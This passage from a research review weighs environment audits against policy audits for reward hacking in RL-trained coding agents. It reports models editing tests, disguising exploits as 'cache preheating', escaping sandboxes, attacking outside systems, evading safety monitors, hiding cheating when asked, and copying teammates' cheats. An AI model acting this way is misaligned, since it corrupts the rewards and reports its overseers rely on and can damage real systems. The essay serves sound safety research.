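The much higher rate of reward hacking when the grader's code is visible shows that the repaired tasks still have many flaws. The tasks look fairly secure when the code is hidden, but a policy in training could learn about some of the flaws from thousands of rewards, even if it never read the code.

The method can repair only the flaws its hacker finds, and some tasks have no adequate grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the sandbox the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The Terminal-Bench project has adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks. But these experiments all concern evaluation, and none involved training a model on the repaired tasks to see whether it hacked less.

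### Repairs before and during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) ran such a training experiment with a related method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples that included 3,000 hacks, then trained it on 256 coding environments with eight kinds of loophole. During training, a program checked passing rollouts for signs of an exploit, such as changes to the tests. A larger model then repaired the environment, and the repair took effect only if the exploit now failed and known good solutions still passed.

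The rollout that exposed the flaw kept its reward. Penalizing it might have taught the model to disguise its exploits. In a separate run, where a monitor read the model's reasoning and cancelled the reward for apparent hacks, the model began to describe reading the test data as "cache preheating".

| When the repairs took place | Environments repaired | Average share of rollouts that hacked | Held-out tasks solved honestly in eight attempts |
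|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, one environment at a time | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, with repairs copied to similar environments | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, with repairs copied to similar environments | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The third row shows that most of the improvement came from copying repairs. Before training, the repair model fixed only six environments directly, but copying those fixes to another 186 prevented as much hacking as repairs during the run. Comparing only the second row with the last therefore makes repairs before training look much less useful than they were. Copying should work best when many environments share the same code, as they did here.

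Repairs during training reached 64 environments that earlier repairs had missed. The difference in held-out success (46.7% versus 41.7%) is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap widely and Lu and colleagues spread their 20 runs over nearly as many conditions.

Lu and colleagues tried to remove suspicious environments by dropping any task with a flagged rollout, but hacking ended up slightly more common than with no intervention. By step 55, only five of the 256 tasks were left. Each task had 16 rollouts at a time, so even a low rate of false alarms was enough to remove most tasks.

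Repairing environments late in training can leave the model's tendency to hack intact. Lu and colleagues began repairing environments after hacks had reached 88% of training rollouts. Hacking in those environments fell to zero within two steps, but at the end of the run the model still hacked in 86% of attempts on held-out tasks whose loopholes remained open. This is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint after finding a serious flaw, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

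### Environments from outside suppliers

Developers also buy environments, and a supplier may know little about what happens to them after the sale. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI developers for a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of quality. One founder said a grader takes "many many iterations" to get right.

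Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. One supplier, Mechanize, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so training on a broken task can waste more money than the task cost to buy. The people Barber and Denain interviewed described quality control as the main obstacle to making more environments. Suppliers have to manage many contractors and check that they aren't having a language model do the work.

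Suppliers don't always see how buyers use their environments. This is a serious disadvantage, since Zarov and colleagues found many kinds of flaw only by reading rollouts from training. If several developers buy the same environment and none of them reports a flaw, each has to discover it separately.

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives a buyer's view in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. In one example, a simulated sales database returns old information when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on that information, gets a low reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer-support environment rewards the agent for marking a problem as resolved, even if the customer still has it.

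Auriel W recommends reading rollouts to decide whether the model or the environment caused each failure. If the environment fails in more than 5% of episodes, the developer should fix it before blaming the model. The 5% figure is a rule of thumb, and a lower rate could still harm training if the failures always punish the same good behaviour.

Suppliers describe some of the same checks. Turing, which builds tasks for AI developers, says that validating a task costs more than building it. The company says it runs automated checks and has strong models try to solve and exploit each task before further review. This is a company's description of its own product, so it is better evidence of what buyers ask for than of how well the checks work.

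In November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun announced a plan to audit environments that data suppliers sell to Chinese AI developers. Their team would work inside the companies with safety staff to find and repair flawed environments, and would publish regular reports on common failures. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They say they have good relations with several developers, but they had no audit results at the time.

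### A checklist in order of cost

The easiest checks need only a script. For example, Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for task writers, requires that an empty submission fail and that the reference solution pass. The review for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer version with 74 tasks, adds expert reviewers, a model that judges each task, and an agent that tries to cheat. The table combines these checks with others from the audits above, roughly in order of effort.

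| Check | How to do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The task is complete | Confirm that the instructions and all necessary files are present | Tests that demand something the instructions never mention |
| The reference solution passes | Run it through the grader several times | Tests that reject other correct solutions |
| Wrong solutions fail | Submit nothing, a constant answer, a random guess and a spoiled copy of the reference solution | Wrong work that looks plausible |
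| Answers do not leak | Search the files, project history, feedback and error messages, and try to reach the project online | Answers the model has memorized or can infer |
| The model cannot change the grading | Try to edit the tests, the grader and the tools they use | Programs tailored to tests the model can read |
| The task is solvable from its instructions | Have a person or model attempt it without seeing the reference solution | Rare but valid solutions that the grader rejects |
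| Adversarial search fails | Have a strong model attack the grader, with and without access to its code | Exploits beyond the attacker's ability |
| Rollouts look honest | Read top-scoring attempts and investigate identical scores throughout training | Exploits that resemble good work, and those already reinforced before the audit |

Even the first check finds problems. Zarov and colleagues found that some tasks in R2E-Gym, the collection Rajan audited for weak tests, had empty instructions, and that 982 tasks in another collection lacked a program they needed.

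Showing that a task can be solved is harder without a reference solution. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time, and all 128 about 8% of the time. A developer who discards every task with no successes will lose some that are hard but solvable.

A task can pass a careful review and still have flaws. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of about three hours of human review each, and the designers also had an agent try to cheat. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 28 of the 89 tasks still changed in the next version after the wider community reviewed them. Counts of the hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 also differ. Zhong and colleagues found 13, while the later paper on their method found 47.

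*The Verification Horizon* concludes from experiments with coding agents that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy becomes more capable. Developers can rerun the scripted checks whenever someone edits an environment. The adversarial search also needs repeating whenever the policy becomes substantially stronger, even if the environment hasn't changed.

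## Can environment audits replace policy audits?

An environment audit looks for ways that training could reward the wrong behaviour, while a policy audit looks for the wrong behaviour in a trained model. Both take a lot of expert time, so a developer might hope to skip the policy audit if the training environments are sound.

Whether environment audits can replace policy audits depends on what the developer wants to know. Inspecting environments may be enough to find out why models keep gaming a test and to stop it. But to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, the developer would have to infer from the environments what the model learned, and there is much less evidence that anyone can do this.

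### Fixing a flaw once

Repairing an environment helps every model that trains in it later. If the DeepChem test also checked weights and identifiers, no future model could earn reward by ignoring them. A policy audit must be repeated for each new model, and it finds bad behavior only after training has reinforced it. By then, repairing the environment may not be enough. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, models that had already learned to hack kept hacking wherever a loophole remained.

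Another advantage of auditing environments is that they don't react to inspection, whereas a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 noticed that users and a grader preferred different coding styles, treated the conflict as a test, and wrote code in the users' style. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

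Anthropic makes the broadest claim for environment audits, which is that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It counts an environment as flawed if a model can cheat in it or if no model can solve it without cheating. Anthropic doesn't quantify the contribution, and it adds that cheating in training is not the only cause of alignment problems. But it did test what happens when a model trains only on flawed environments.

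### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic took a model of the same class as its large Opus models and trained it on 80 real environments that monitors or reviewers had found hackable. The company considered this a plausible picture of a training run without its usual efforts to prevent hacking.

The model learned to hack, and its written reasoning often focused on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Researchers then tested it in simulated scenarios, where another language model invented the result of every tool call. The model escaped its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems to get the answers to its test. It was also willing to interfere with the calculation of its own reward, and it kept trying to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack, and several released Claude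 models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

The model appeared aligned in other evaluations, where there was no clear grader or no way to score highly by misbehaving. Anthropic found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. Ordinary behavioural evaluations gave little indication of a problem.

An environment audit would have revealed the problem before the run started, since reviewers and monitors had already flagged all 80 environments. This is a good reason to fund environment audits, but a weaker reason to stop auditing models. Policy audits also revealed the problem once researchers wrote scenarios with a grader to satisfy. A developer who knows that a model trained with flawed graders can include such a grader in its tests, so policy auditors can use the environment audit to decide what to test.

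All 80 environments in the experiment were also hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production mix during the April freeze, and some of those had other faults. A few flawed environments among many sound ones might have a much smaller effect. The comparison with the earlier version of the model also combines the effects of hacking and a large amount of extra reinforcement learning. Training the same starting model on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the two. Further runs with 5%, 10% and 50% of the flaws left in would show how many are tolerable.

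### What the pre-release audits missed

In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The audits had found milder forms of the same behaviour, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on or took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution.

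Some of the tools that policy auditors rely on gave misleading results even when records of the incidents were available. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they missed the most worrying incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies.

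These failures do not strongly support environment audits, because inspecting environments did not explain the behaviour. Anthropic searched its training data and production models back to the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. Some training transcripts contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it.

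Anthropic found that adding more environments designed for alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. So the useful discovery was that the mix of environments lacked something. An auditor looking for loopholes could have inspected every environment correctly and still missed this.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better on real systems than the 30% figure suggests. Still, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs such an estimate, and a list of environment flaws can't provide one.

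### Why nobody can clear an environment for every policy

There is also a mathematical limit on what an environment audit can promise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which training uses instead. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which:

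proxy reward of B > proxy reward of A

true reward of B < true reward of A

A pair of reward functions, one proxy and one true, is hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is allowed, every pair is hackable unless both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score.

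The proof depends on a policy's expected reward being an average of the rewards for the things it does, weighted by how often it does each one. If two reward functions assign different relative values to those things, some change in how often the policy does them will raise its expected reward under one function and lower it under the other.

Suppose a policy working on the DeepChem task writes a correct patch with probability c and a certain wrong patch with probability w, and otherwise submits nothing. The grader accepts every correct patch and 1% of the wrong ones:

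true reward = c

proxy reward = c + 0.01 × w

If a grader accepts every correct patch but also accepts a particular wrong patch 1% of the time, a policy that writes a correct patch 0.5% of the time, and never the wrong one, has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.005. A policy that always writes the wrong patch has a proxy reward of 0.01 and a true reward of zero. Switching from the first policy to the second doubles the proxy reward but eliminates all the correct patches. Reducing the grader's error rate to one in a million would not make this pair of rewards unhackable, because the first policy could succeed even less often.

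An auditor can't certify an environment for all policies unless the grader ranks them exactly as the designer would. Nobody has such a grader for most coding tasks, let alone for open-ended questions.

The theorem is less discouraging for a developer with a particular policy in mind, because it proves that a harmful change exists but not that training would produce it. If a policy already solves half its tasks, a wrong patch that the grader accepts 1% of the time does worse than the average rollout, so GRPO would make it rarer. The weak tests in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment were also hackable by this definition, yet the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow. Skalse and colleagues also show that, for any finite set of policies, some useful proxies are unhackable even though they don't match the true reward exactly.

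An auditor could therefore offer a limited certificate, for example that no known exploit should spread when a given policy trains with a given recipe. Such a certificate depends on the policy as well as the environment, as exposure does. It also goes out of date, because auditors usually attack an environment with the best model they have, and the training run is meant to produce a better one.

They can partly make up for this by letting the attacking model read the grader's code, as in the hardening experiments on Terminal-Bench. But in those experiments, the stronger Claude Opus 5 could still exploit some of the repaired graders without seeing their code.

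### When the same flaw has different effects

Two models can also learn different things from the same flawed environment. In *Countdown-Code*, some models left the editable tests alone in a first round of reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on solutions of which about 1.2% were hacks, they cheated on most problems in a second round in the same environment.

Repairing environments can still help. An auditor could have found the editable tests before either round of training, and protecting them would have blocked that way of cheating both times. This case also shows the danger of leaving a known flaw alone because earlier models never exploited it. A developer who reasoned this way after the first round would have been wrong about the second, and inspecting the environment again would not have revealed why.

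Auditors could also check the fine-tuning data. About 190 of the roughly 15,600 solutions (1.2%) are hacks, and a stricter grader could probably find most of them if it recognized the hacking method. Hacks that nobody knows how to detect would be harder to find.

The wording of a prompt can also change what a model learns from a loophole. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat and trained it in some of Anthropic's coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in situations that had little to do with passing tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

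The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions learns to disregard what people want in other situations too, and is less likely to learn this when it has permission to exploit the tests.

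Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up this work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they found some of the same misalignment outside a developer's production environments.

An audit that counted loopholes or measured false-positive rates would have given both versions of MacDiarmid and colleagues' environments the same result. A careful auditor could record the prompt's wording, since the prompt is part of the environment, but only training models with both prompts and comparing their behaviour showed that the wording mattered. Permitting reward hacking in the prompt isn't a complete remedy, since Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

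### Habits that come from the whole mix

Most environment audits inspect one environment at a time. Such an audit may miss reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every environment, including those with no flaws. An accurate grader gives a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one the same reward.

To tell these models apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on documents about a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. They needed to change both beliefs because a model that knew only the grader's preference might have assumed that users shared it. They then compared how often each copy used a given style:

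gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the users prefer it)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. For example, a change from 98% to 99% halves the number of exceptions, and the logit scale keeps it from looking trivial.

The same calculation, applied to the earlier results on broken promises, gives a gap of about 4.2 for the late version of o3 (87% versus 9%) and about 0.7 for the earlier one (40% versus 24%).

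Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's style also grew during training. When the documents set users against the company's leadership or against an invented EU law, the gap changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the grader's preferences more influential, rather than making the model easier to sway in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained to reward hack. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

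The growth during training may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The training of Olmo 3 and o3 differed in many ways, and nobody yet knows which difference matters, so an auditor who inspected both sets of environments would not know which features to compare.

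The variety of environments in the training mix may help predict reward hacking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

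Adding varied, well-built environments might make individual exploits rarer and reward-seeking more common. Suppose a training run divides 10,000 updates equally among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 opportunities for reinforcement. With 1,000 environments, it has ten. A habit of predicting what the grader will check could earn reward in all 10,000 updates in either case.

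A trait can also spread just because it accompanies rewarded work. Soubki and colleagues distinguish such "hitchhiker" traits from reward hacking because the reward need not target them. In such cases, an auditor might find no grader error to fix.

A supporter of environment audits could respond by auditing the whole mix and adding tasks in which pleasing the grader and doing the job lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt this would be enough. A model that correctly anticipates what the new graders reward would score well on those tasks too, so training would have nothing to penalize. At present, finding out whether a run has produced a reward-seeking model requires testing the model.

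### Do newer models cheat less?

If developers are getting better at repairing environments, newer models should cheat less on the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results from the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives cheating rates for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here means tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

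AISI ran a different test, on security exercises. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the results, gives the share of attempts in which each model tried to cheat. The table compares models within each company because companies train their models differently.

| Test | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5% |
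| AISI | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |

The clearest improvement is between the two Opus models, which belong to the same product line. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, well below the older model's score, though that score is uncertain too. The Gemini models differ in more than age, because Flash is a faster, cheaper line. Rates can only be compared within each test, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, for example, both have a rate of 14.1% but attempted different tasks.

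AISI's results show no steady decline. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

OpenAI's more recent models did better in Gray Swan's test. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. OpenAI also reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions, such as getting around controls. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably cheat less on tasks like Gray Swan's. However, in Cursor's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 depended more on leaked fixes than Opus 4.6 did.

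A low average can also hide situations in which a model nearly always takes a shortcut. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would evaluate "your ability" to play. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of ability as what a player can work out by its own thinking, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. The model may have first taken "your ability" to include the tools it could use. If so, it is debatable whether the first 20 attempts were cheating. With only five attempts under the new wording, the true rate of engine use could still be as high as 45%.

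AISI's tests also suggest that some cheating escapes policy audits. All five models cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. Reading the models' reasoning didn't identify every case either.

Even a real fall in cheating doesn't show that environment audits caused it. Anthropic credits its environment repairs, but it also found that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking. Some models may have become better at recognizing tests. If developers published the share of flawed environments in each training run, researchers could check whether models from cleaner runs cheat less.

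### Using both

Some cheating begins after training, so no inspection of training environments could find it. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

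Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A policy audit that tests each agent alone would miss much of this too, so auditors need to test models that work in teams as teams.

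The two kinds of audit can also support each other. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* is a policy audit that plants loopholes in command-line tasks, which requires auditors to understand the environment well enough to add a flaw and detect its use. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits the warning doesn't mention, which matters because a developer can't list every loophole in advance.

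Policy audits can also inform environment audits. Højmark and colleagues describe evidence that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between environments that are easier and harder to hack. If that holds for other models, auditors could use a model's internal states to decide which environments to inspect first.

Environment audits can't replace policy audits, although they deserve much of the effort when the aim is to prevent hacking. A developer could repair flaws in the environments before training, then use a list of the flaws that still reached training to choose tests for the finished model. For instance, if many graders accepted fabricated results, the policy auditors should check whether the model also fabricates results in settings without such graders.

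| Problem | Environment audit | Policy audit |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts wrong work | Detects the kinds of wrong work that testers submit | Detects it only if the model produces such work during the audit |
| Leaked answers or editable tests | Detects most known routes before training | Detects a habit of using them, but may not reveal where it began |
| Exploits beyond the auditors' ability | Misses them | May catch them if the model uses one and leaves evidence |
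| Hacks in fine-tuning data | Misses them unless the audit includes the data | Can detect the habit if the tests offer a similar opportunity |
| Hacking that leads to wider misbehaviour | Can identify a risk, but not what the model learned | Detects it in the situations that auditors test |
| Reward-seeking learned from sound graders | Misses it | Can detect it by changing beliefs about the grader, unless the model recognizes the test |
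| Unwanted traits that accompany good work | Usually misses them | Detects them if auditors know what to look for |
| Harmful behaviour in unusual situations | Misses it | Misses it unless auditors recreate the situation |
| Cheating copied from other agents after training | Misses it | Can detect it if several agents work together in the test |
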